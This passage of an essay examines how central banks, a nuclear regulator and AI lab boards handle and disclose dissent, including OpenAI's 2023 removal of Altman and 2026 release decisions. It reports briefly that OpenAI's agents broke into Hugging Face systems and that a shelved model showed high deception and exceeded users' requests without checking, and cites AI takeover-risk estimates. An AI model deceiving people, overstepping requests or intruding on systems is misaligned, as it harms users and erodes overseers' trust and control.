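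The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker than the evidence that they asked fewer questions. The 3.5% increase (about 3 percentage points) comes from a prediction based on the topics each person discussed, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a more detailed topic model. They also found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of who disagreed.

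When a board has to judge whether an AI model is safe, it could matter more that directors ask fewer questions than that they openly disagree slightly less often. A director who doesn't know enough to oppose a release may still be able to ask why a test covered only English, and the answer could change another director's vote.

### Whether the decisions improved

Hansen and colleagues tried to weigh the extra preparation against the loss of debate by measuring influence. They counted a member as influential if her colleagues later talked about the topics she had raised, giving more weight to colleagues who were influential themselves. After 1993, newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity.

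Hansen and colleagues conclude that preparation probably mattered at least as much as conformity. This is plausible, but the measure can't show whether Greenspan took up a subject because a newcomer had raised it or because both had read the same news. Influence also doesn't establish accuracy, and the researchers don't claim that the Fed set better interest rates as a result.

Iaryczower and colleagues estimate whether members made better recommendations. Their model treats the economy at each meeting as needing either higher or lower rates, and they infer from the pattern of recommendations which was needed and how well each member could tell. Members in the model want to set the right rate, but also want outsiders to think them competent and unbiased. Publicity therefore makes members with a known leaning suppress it. The researchers estimate that, over the whole period, this improved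 recommendations more than conformity harmed them, which favours publishing the discussion. They also estimate that publicity helped in recessions but made errors more common in booms.

The answer depends heavily on the model, because nobody can directly observe which interest rate was right. The mechanism is still relevant to an AI lab, where a director with valuable shares might be embarrassed if the public read that she had brushed aside a safety concern. But publicity could also discourage a cautious director from raising a half-formed worry, and the Fed evidence doesn't settle which effect would be larger on a company board.

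The Bank of England wanted published transcripts to make committee members prepare more, but not conform more. *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (Warsh, 2014) reviewed the Bank's practices after a member of parliament asked why it did not publish full transcripts as the Fed did. At the time, the committee met over two days, debating freely on the first and mostly reading out prepared positions on the second. The review recommended publishing transcripts of only the second day, based partly on evidence from the LSE researcher Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey. An LSE blog described the review as a strong defence of frank private deliberation. The Bank adopted the plan in 2015, with transcripts to be published after eight years.

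Hansen and colleagues think this arrangement makes sense because members have done their thinking by the second day. An outsider who reads the transcript learns how each member justified her position but not how she reached it, and any doubts she dropped on the first day stay private.

### Minority votes as forecasts

The Bank of England's committee has nine members with one vote each, and the Bank publishes how each member voted. Meade puts their rate of dissent at about 17% of votes in the years after mid-1998, compared with 7.5% at the Fed. Between June 1997 and June 2006, about two-thirds of the committee's meetings ended in a split vote.

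Published votes therefore don't have to be nearly unanimous, even though they are in Korea. The Bank's committee members are individually accountable to parliament for their votes and have no strong tradition of uniting behind their chair, so an outsider can read a dissent as an ordinary difference of opinion rather than a sign of crisis.

The economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen tested in 2004 whether these dissents help to forecast interest rates. Her measure was the average rate that the members voted for, minus the rate that the committee adopted:

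skew = average of the members' preferred rates − rate adopted

Suppose six of nine members vote to keep the rate at 4% and three vote for 4.25%. The average vote is about 4.08%, which is 0.08 points above the chosen rate, so the skew is +0.08. She found that a positive skew tended to come before a rise and a negative one before a cut, even after she took account of what financial markets expected. *Predicting Bank of England's asset purchase decisions with MPC voting records* found a similar pattern for the Bank's bond-buying. When a minority voted to buy more, the committee was more likely to buy more at its next meeting.

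This is some of the best evidence that published dissent is informative, but it doesn't prove that the dissenters were right. They may notice a change in the economy first. A committee that prefers to move slowly may also follow its boldest members a month later, even if their judgement is no better. After a five-to-four vote, the dissenters need only one member to change her mind to gain a majority.

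On July 30, 2025, Fed governors Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman voted to cut interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, while the majority kept them steady. It was the first time since 1993 that two governors had dissented at the same meeting. Both published their reasons, which included signs of a weakening job market, and the committee cut rates at its next meeting. In December 2025, the committee voted nine to three for a quarter-point cut. Stephen Miran wanted a larger cut, while Austan Goolsbee and Jeffrey Schmid wanted none.

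A forecaster who had followed the July dissents would have done well, but the dissenters' motives are harder to determine. President Trump was publicly demanding lower rates and would soon choose the next chair, and Waller was a candidate. Waller may have been acting on his reading of the data, trying to please the president, or both. MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026), a January note from the bank, predicted a lasting rise in dissent, the size of which would depend partly on the new chair and on how political the Fed became.

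*The effect of FOMC votes on financial markets* (Madeira and Madeira, 2018) found that after the Fed began to include votes in its press statements, share prices tended to rise after unanimous decisions and fall after split ones. But most dissenters in the data wanted higher interest rates, which are usually bad for shares, so the fall may have had more to do with the direction of the dissent than with the disagreement itself.

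### Dissent at a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, makes decisions that are more like an AI lab's. It has up to five commissioners, who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The commissioners settle most policy questions in writing. The staff send them a paper, and each commissioner returns a vote with comments, sometimes several pages long. The NRC generally publishes these votes with its instructions to the staff.

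In February 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted four to one to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented. The Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan had happened less than a year earlier, and he wanted a binding commitment that the new reactors would include the resulting safety improvements before they operated. The majority thought the NRC could impose those improvements through its ordinary procedures.

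An outsider can learn much more from Jaczko's reasons than from the vote count. He and the majority disagreed about whether to require the changes before or after granting the licence. He wasn't saying that the design was bound to fail, and the majority wasn't rejecting the lessons of Fukushima. Directors could easily have the same disagreement about an AI model whose safeguards are unfinished, and a bare vote of four to one would make it look like a dispute over whether the model was dangerous.

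The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Years without an accident can't settle who was right, and the same is true after a resignation over AI safety. The Bank of England's dissenters, by contrast, can check their votes against the next few months of economic data.

NRC employees who disagree with an official decision on technical grounds can also submit a written "differing professional opinion." Managers then appoint a small panel of people who were not involved in the decision, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the places. The panel reports to a senior official, who must rule on the disagreement and explain the ruling. The employee can appeal. The NRC can publish the file afterwards if the employee agrees. Staff can also use a less formal procedure, called non-concurrence, to attach their objection to a document before managers approve it.

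Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the formal procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should not keep running until its owner had shown that the equipment could withstand the shaking. The NRC rejected his opinion in 2014, and then his appeal. Newspapers reported the dispute before the NRC published the file.

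Peck's case shows that an employee can get a documented answer to a safety objection without being able to stop anything. It is harder to judge whether staff feel safe using the procedure. NRC policy forbids retaliation, but a supervisor can punish someone in ways that are hard to prove, such as a less favorable appraisal or duller work. A low number of filings wouldn't show that staff feel safe, because, like a unanimous record, it could reflect either agreement or fear of objecting.

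Anthropic sends internal criticism of a Risk Report to its board and trust, which is partly equivalent to the NRC's process. The NRC's process also includes a right of appeal and a review by people who didn't make the decision, either of which might bring up a fact that the main report left out.

### How a company board differs

Fed governors serve terms of up to 14 years and don't risk their seats by voting against the chair. Regional presidents must be reappointed every five years, but mostly by people outside the committee. Even so, newcomers asked fewer questions once they knew that outsiders would read the transcripts. If publicity has that effect on people with secure jobs, it may well have a stronger effect on company directors, whose colleagues can often keep them from being renominated.

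Public officials have recently become less secure in their jobs too. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 and tried to remove a Fed governor, Lisa Cook, two months later. Older evidence on how freely such officials dissent may no longer be a good guide.

Central bankers owe their duty to the public, but company directors normally owe theirs to the company. Lawmakers expect central bankers to explain their votes, while a director who publishes a doubt about the company's product could help someone sue it. OpenAI's directors are closer to public officials on safety questions, because the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission. But their statements could still be used in a lawsuit, so they have more reason than a Fed governor to word them carefully.

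The Fed and the Bank of England also face nearly the same question many times a year, so outsiders learn which members usually favour higher rates and can tell when one of them votes out of character. The committee can reverse a mistake at its next meeting, and a member who was outvoted may prevail then. An AI lab's board would vote less often, and each release would involve a different model and different evidence. If a director voted no for the first time, outsiders would have little basis for judging whether she was unusually cautious or had seen something unusually bad.

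## Board disagreement at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023

OpenAI's directors have had one public fight. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job five days later. Journalists, an outside review and a lawsuit by Elon Musk have since revealed much of what the directors wrote and thought, making this the best-documented board conflict at an AI lab. Outsiders know far less about the decisions of 2026. A few cases can't establish how often such boards disagree, but the 2023 case shows how long a serious disagreement can stay hidden.

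### The vote to remove Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave his job as CEO and his seat on the board. The board wrote that it had concluded, after "a deliberative review process", that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no example, did not mention a dispute about safety and did not publish a vote count.

The vote count can nearly be worked out from the board's membership. The board had six members: Altman, chairman Greg Brockman, and the four whom the notice lists as remaining. Those four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Under Delaware's default rules, the board could not have acted by written consent, because Altman would have had to sign. A meeting needed four directors for a quorum, so if Altman and Brockman stayed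 away, all four of the others had to attend, and three yes votes were enough.

Toner and McCauley voted to remove Altman, according to a 2024 Time article, as did Sutskever, according to *OpenAI showdown*, a Reuters report reprinted by Republic World. Most accounts count D'Angelo as the fourth vote, although Time refers at one point to only three directors who fired Altman. The vote was probably four to none, with two directors absent. The board could accurately have said that the directors who took part were unanimous, but one of them publicly changed sides within three days.

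The vote also came long after the disagreement began. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He had discussed it with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he compiled evidence at the request of board members. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he confirmed that he sent the resulting 52-page memo only to the independent directors. He also testified that he had waited until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman, which is the kind of delay Warther's model predicts.

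### A letter with 700 signatures

OpenAI nearly collapsed over the weekend. Brockman resigned within hours. Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive, pushed for Altman and Brockman to return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI. On November 19 the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. He threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

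On November 20, employees sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unless all the directors resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. By Fried and Reiter's count, 700 of the 770 employees, about 91%, made this threat.

At least two of the letter's signers had reasons other than confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, later told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", according to trial coverage on the website SarkariForms. Employees also held valuable OpenAI shares, which a mass departure could have made worthless.

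Sutskever signed too, although his memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", a description he still confirmed under oath in 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He therefore seems to have changed his mind about the consequences of removing Altman, and there is little sign that he had come to trust him, although his reversal looked like a retraction from outside.

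On the night of November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return under a new board. D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

| Director in early November 2023 | Vote on removing Altman | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Not known to have taken part | Returned as chief executive, and to the board in March 2024 |
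| Greg Brockman | Not known to have taken part | Returned as president, but not to the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | For | Left the board, and left OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Helen Toner | For | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | For | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | For, by most accounts | Stayed on the board |

Unlike the defeated dissenters in Warther's model, OpenAI's directors had enough votes. Most of them still lost their seats, because employees, who were not on the board, could undo the decision by leaving and taking the company's value with them. A director thinking about opposing management at an AI lab has to estimate how the staff will react as well as how her colleagues will vote, and the formal models of boards don't include the staff.

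### Trust or safety

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened inside the board.

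The directors who voted to remove Altman have described the decision in partly similar terms. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour that "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra (see also Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). She also described complaints from senior executives and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour, and said that other people at the company had started copying the dishonesty.

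But some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the company's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about the release of GPT-4 Turbo and asked David Schizer, their paid expert witness and a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume it was true. He answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

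Schizer's answer reconciles the two explanations. OpenAI's directors had no laboratory of their own and depended on executives to tell them which models had been through which reviews. If they couldn't believe the chief executive about that, they couldn't supervise safety, whatever they thought of any particular model. McCauley likewise said that the nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she was worried because "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". So the review was probably right that no dangerous product set off the vote, but the vote was still related to safety.

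Neither the review nor the testimony is neutral. The review was OpenAI's own, and the company released only a summary, after Altman was back in charge. The testimony came from former directors and executives whose own judgment the crisis had put in question, in a lawsuit where Musk's side wanted to make Altman look untrustworthy. Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, but his claims concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman. The best evidence that they sincerely doubted his honesty is their notice of November 17, 2023, because they wrote it before there was a trial or a failure to justify.

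### What an outsider could have known a month earlier

In mid-October 2023, no public information clearly indicated that OpenAI's board would soon remove Sam Altman. An outsider could have worked out from the list of directors that four of the six had enough votes to remove him. A careful observer might also have noticed that three directors had left that year. Before they left, the board had nine members, and four votes would not have been a majority. Each departure could be explained by ordinary reasons, such as a conflict of interest or a run for president.

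Another clue came that month, when Toner, then an OpenAI director, and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a research paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude. A reader could fairly have inferred that the board disagreed about releases, but Toner later said the crucial dispute was about Altman's candour, which the paper doesn't discuss.

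More of the usual disclosure would hardly have helped. If OpenAI had published its board votes every month, readers in October 2023 would have found no vote on Altman's position, because the directors waited to vote until they were ready to win. Full minutes might not have revealed much either, because Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors separately, and a chief executive who sits on the board can read its minutes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had the same problem in Israel, where they learned that a chief executive had been pushed out only by interviewing directors. Someone would have had to interview OpenAI's directors individually and in confidence to find out what they thought.

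The delay after the vote was also long. The public got one sentence of explanation in November 2023 and a summary of the outside review four months later. Testimony came out only because Musk sued. Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after the vote, and jurors heard the directors' testimony after two and a half years.

### OpenAI releases one model and shelves another

OpenAI made two major but opposing release decisions in September 2026. On September 1, it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) why it planned to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity. A model in this category can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of the model's development after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform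 for sharing AI models. It described its new safeguards and concluded that they reduced the risk enough to release the model.

The company calls itself "we" throughout the announcement, which does not name the people who made the decision or mention either board, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or a vote. The committee had the final say on whether to release models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked about his views. The announcement could have read the same even if a committee member had pressed for the delays or opposed the release.

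Four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that, according to head of safety systems Saachi Jain, the model had shown high levels of deception and was too willing to exceed users' requests without checking with them. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that the decision came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same underlying model while it worked on the problems.

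This is reasonably good evidence that somebody at OpenAI with the power to stop a release was willing to use it, but it doesn't show who. Altman or someone he designated could have made the decision under the company's ordinary procedure. The SSC could have ordered a halt. It could also have signalled that it would, and the executives might then have acted first to avoid a formal order. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without a government. He argues that no private company should be trusted with such choices, an objection that applies whichever part of OpenAI decided.

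The model's poor test results are enough to explain the shelving, and the staff who ran the tests could have reached the same conclusion without Paul Christiano. He had joined the SSC only 19 days before, but the timing alone is weak evidence that he had a role in the decision.

### A director who says in public that labs should stop

Christiano is the clearest example of an AI lab director whose view of the danger is publicly known. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He was later a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and resigned before taking a US government post in April 2024. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed him on September 9, 2026, it called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and said that people who would challenge prevailing assumptions made the foundation's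 own governance stronger.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, is less generous. Christiano's appointment came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices, about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline for the Foundation to have a second director from outside the business's board. Even after the appointment, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on both boards. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI may have needed someone by October and still have chosen a person it expected to disagree with it.

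In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote on the day of the announcement that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs not based on a precise model. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and asked people to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

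By November he was blunter, describing the coming year on a podcast as "looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This may be less of a change than the headline suggests, because his earlier figure of 4% was already closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%. But he also thought the risk would be well above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions, which does sound more worried than in September.

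He went further, saying the labs should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft and fixing it would take months at least. OpenAI is one of those labs, so a member of its safety committee publicly opposes part of its main activity.

Christiano's public statements fall short of a recorded dissent. He said that he was speaking as a private citizen and was not reporting the board's views. He admitted that few people shared his position, and he didn't say where anyone else at OpenAI or Anthropic stood. Listeners could not learn whether he had proposed a pause to the committee, whether it had voted on one, or how he had voted on any release. If OpenAI ever published his votes, though, his statements would help outsiders interpret them. A vote to approve a release would be more reassuring from someone this worried than from a director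 whose views nobody knew.

People disagree about how freely Christiano can speak. Readers commenting on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the forum LessWrong debated whether being a director had softened his tone. One thought the softening was important context for judging what he really believed. Another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing, perhaps because the danger had come closer. Christiano confirmed in the comments that when he left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company. He also said he held no OpenAI shares, so he has less to lose from speaking than many insiders do.

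Employees have been far more outspoken than directors. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers at several labs criticised their employers online in 2026, and that over 1,000 people signed a petition to slow AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Curi attributes this freedom to speak out to the companies' pressing need for their best researchers, who are hard to replace. OpenAI did fire three employees around the same time, but it accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and it is unclear whether dissent played any part.

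Staff protests don't reliably show outsiders what the board thinks. Directors may share the protesters' concerns, may have heard them and disagreed, or may know about safeguards that the protesters don't.

### Two decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, even if competitors carried on. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment. The version of the policy then in force required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose changes, and the board to approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, the directors took a formal position on this change, which they don't normally do for a model release.

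Jay Kreps, a director whom the trust had appointed, resigned about three months later. Directors leave for many reasons, and the timing is no better evidence of a disagreement than the 2023 departures from OpenAI's board were.

The second decision, in the opposite direction from the first, was to delay the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei announced the delay in an essay on November 30, 2026, and wrote that no incident had prompted it. Under Anthropic's ordinary procedure, the executives could have made this decision themselves, but the board could also have asked for it.

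The table summarizes the cases. "Unknown" means only that the answer is not in the documents and news reports discussed above, though it may be in other published accounts.

| Decision | Who decided | Vote or tally published | Objection by a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes Altman, November 2023 | The board, with at least three of its six members in favour | Not in the board's notice; individual votes emerged later | None known among those who voted; Sutskever reversed himself within days |
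| OpenAI reinstates Altman, November 2023 | The outgoing directors, under pressure from staff and investors | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI plans to release GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "We"; the SSC reportedly had the final say | Not in OpenAI's announcement | Unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation appoints Christiano, September 2026 | The Foundation | Not in the Foundation's announcement | Unknown |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI; which person or body is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
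| Anthropic removes its unilateral pause commitment, February 2026 | The board, if the company followed its policy | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | Announced by Amodei; the board's role is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The blanks in the last column are weak evidence that the directors agreed, because outsiders would probably not have heard of an objection even if there had been one. The same is true of a resignation filing that mentions no disagreement. The blanks also don't show that the companies are suppressing dissent, since boards that agreed would leave the same blanks.

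A director could have objected for reasons other than safety. One who opposed Anthropic's change in February might have thought the company was becoming reckless, while one who opposed the delay in November might have thought it was giving up too much ground to competitors. A report that "a director dissented" would need to include the reason to show whether the objection was a warning about safety.

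### Whether safety-minded directors can do too much

The 2023 crisis is also the main AI case in Fried and Reiter's argument that directors who guard a company's mission can be "worse than useless". Such guardians can override investors, but they don't answer to them and gain nothing personally from the company's success, so nothing restrains them from taking a drastic step. But if enough employees, customers and investors threaten to leave, the guardians have to give way. The investors have then suffered for nothing, and the guardians' opponents come out stronger.

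OpenAI seems to fit. Investors nearly lost everything. Altman returned, most of the directors who had tried to restrain him left, and Sutskever and Murati later started competing companies. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, Fried complained that the old directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", but said he was not calling them bad people or their choice wrong.

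He doesn't think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring solved the problem, because he sees the Foundation's directors as hardly more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He expects the current directors to be cautious, but a governance arrangement has to work for decades, under people nobody has chosen yet. He and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, which has a kill switch, and point out that guardians without one failed at both OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's.

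The best reply is that OpenAI's directors failed because of how they used their power, and that the case is weak evidence about whether they should have had it. They had 52 pages of evidence but gave the public one sentence. Even Shear, whom they had chosen to run the company, had to threaten to resign to see any evidence. Employees who worried about safety were among those best placed to support the board, but Campbell signed the letter against it because all she could see was a company about to fall apart. Dismissing the chief executive was also the largest step the directors could take. An order to hold back one model is much smaller, is easy to reverse, and doesn't force anyone to choose a side permanently. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the reported backlash came from users who said they would switch to a competitor, which was much milder than nine-tenths of the staff threatening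 to quit.

Fried and Reiter could answer that a fuller explanation might not have changed much. Employees with valuable shares had a strong reason to want Altman back whatever the memo contained, and publishing accusations of lying would have invited lawsuits. That is possible, but we can't know how the weekend would have gone if the memo had been public.

A deeper weakness in Fried and Reiter's evidence is that one kind of failure is easier to see than the other. Newspapers report it within hours when guardians do too much, but when they do too little, a model comes out on schedule, and unless it causes an accident, nobody learns that a director had unspoken doubts. A count of known failures will therefore make doing too much look more dangerous than doing too little, even if doing too little is the more common mistake. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but evidence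 from three companies, two of them AI labs, can't show which risk is larger.

It is also hard to establish that the crisis made OpenAI less safe, because we don't know what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Sutskever had distrusted Altman for at least a year and might have left anyway. Murati had campaigned for Altman's return, so her later departure is hard to attribute to the attempt to remove him.

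When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, clients and investors asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told them it could not. Time reported that one of his reasons was that directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust still owe duties to stockholders, so they probably couldn't do anything as drastic. This would reassure an investor, but it also means that a trust-appointed director who wants to stop a release has to justify the decision to stockholders who may lose money by it.

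Toner and McCauley also came to distrust self-regulation, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *The Economist* in 2024, they argued that a company's own safeguards will prove unenforceable under "the pressure of immense profit incentives", so governments must take an active part. Fried and Reiter would let investors overrule the guardians, but Toner and McCauley think much of the pressure comes from investors.

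## Ways AI labs could disclose dissent, and their costs

Outsiders learned how OpenAI's directors voted on Sam Altman mainly from journalists and a lawsuit. AI labs could instead disclose such disagreements routinely, but nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for this. The closest is a September 2026 request from the group Not For Private Gain. It asks OpenAI to publish the 2024 resolution that defines the authority of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and to reveal when and how the committee has used its power to delay or halt models, but not how individual members voted.

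Even when the committee uses that power, the public may not find out. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also asked many other times for more data before its final review, which delayed the model too, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but still couldn't tell when or why the committee had acted.

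Other proposals concern related bodies. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged Anthropic to publish its trust agreement, or at least to let an auditor read it and publish an impression. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, treats how such a board makes decisions as one of five main design choices. There is no detailed plan for disclosing directors' votes, and so no organised opposition to one. Most of the objections below come from other settings, as with Alan Greenspan's warning about publishing the Federal Reserve's discussions.

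### One vote under five designs

Suppose a lab's seven directors vote five to two on March 1 to release a new model, which comes out on March 15. One dissenter, an engineer, thinks outside testers needed more than four days to look for dangerous hacking abilities. The other, a retired banker, wants the company to settle a copyright lawsuit first. The engineer leaves the board in September, and the banker stays.

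| Design | Who learns of the dissent | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tally | Everyone | Five for, two against | March 15, with the release |
| Named dissents with reasons | Everyone | Who voted no, and both reasons | March 15, with the release |
| Publication after two years | Everyone | Who voted no, and both reasons | March, two years later |
| Confidential notice | An attorney general, a regulator or the company's trustees | Who voted no, and both reasons | Within days of the vote, before the release |
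| Departing director's statement | Everyone | The engineer's account only | September, if she chooses to write one |

The tally makes the release look more worrying than it should, because only one of the two no votes was about safety. Of these designs, only the confidential notice informs anyone in time to stop the release, but the public learns nothing from it.

Any design would have to define which decisions it covers. Anthropic's executives normally decide on releases without a board vote, so a rule that covered only board votes would miss most releases. It would also give executives at any lab a reason to keep awkward questions away from the directors. To avoid this, a lab could list the covered decisions in advance, such as releasing a model in its highest risk category or weakening its safety policy, and publish an entry for each one even when the board didn't vote. An entry showing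 that the chief executive made the decision without a board vote would still be useful.

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general already partly define "safety and security issues". The phrase includes everything that SSC members decide in that role, as Not For Private Gain noted in an earlier update. The group complains that OpenAI has not explained what else the phrase covers.

### Publishing the tally

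A tally takes little work to produce and reveals almost nothing that would help an attacker. It's also the only one of the five designs that works with a secret ballot, so a director could vote no without her colleagues being sure who had.

The main objection is that the board would settle the matter before the meeting. In the example, the chair calls both opponents in February, and the published vote is 7–0. This worry is realistic, because Korean boards publish every outside director's vote and still almost never split.

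How the chair got the engineer's vote on the telephone matters a great deal, though, and the seven-to-nil tally doesn't show it. He may have won her over by giving the testers two more weeks, in which case the prospect of publication made the release safer. Or he may have told her that a split vote would embarrass the company, and she gave in.

Investors could make the pressure worse. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and a five-to-two vote might move the price, though it is hard to predict which way. A company that had advertised a long unanimous record would be especially keen to avoid its first split. People could get used to disagreement on an AI lab's board, as they have at the Bank of England, but that would take years. In the meantime, every split would look like a crisis, and directors might learn to avoid splitting.

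### Adding names and reasons

People can check the engineer's reason for her vote. Reporters can ask the testers whether they had only four days, and other experts can judge whether that was enough. Readers can see from the banker's reason that his vote has nothing to do with dangerous abilities.

Publishing dissenters' reasons could make directors more guarded, as publishing transcripts seems to have done at the Federal Reserve. But a short statement written by the dissenter after the vote exposes much less of the discussion than a transcript, and is closer to the written votes of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Colleagues may still say less to a director they expect to go public, though a rule against quoting them could limit this.

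Directors might also dissent for show, or to protect themselves. In the earlier worked example, an outspoken director objected to 45% of unsafe releases and 4.5% of safe ones, so her no vote by itself raised the estimated risk that a release was unsafe from 10% to 53%. Suppose that publication leads her to oppose a fifth of the releases she would otherwise have approved, to avoid blame if something goes wrong. She now objects to 56% of unsafe releases and about 24% of safe ones, and her no vote raises the risk only to 21%. Her yes votes are as reassuring as before, because she withholds the same fraction of them for safe and unsafe releases.

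Requiring a reason for each dissent helps discourage directors from voting no just to protect themselves, because readers will notice if the explanation is always the same vague paragraph. Outside directors in the United States seldom pay damages themselves, so they have less need for this protection than Chinese directors do. A director who wants to impress an audience is harder to discourage, since a named dissent gives her the attention she wants.

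Lawsuits are a more serious risk. If the model later helped someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers could cite the engineer's statement as evidence that the board knew the testing was thin. A published dissent also helps lawyers decide whether to sue, and a company's lawyers will take that into account when advising directors. Once a lawsuit is under way, the hospital's lawyers could probably get the same evidence even if the dissent were unpublished, because each side in an American lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Musk's lawsuit, for example, brought out a 52-page memo that OpenAI had never published.

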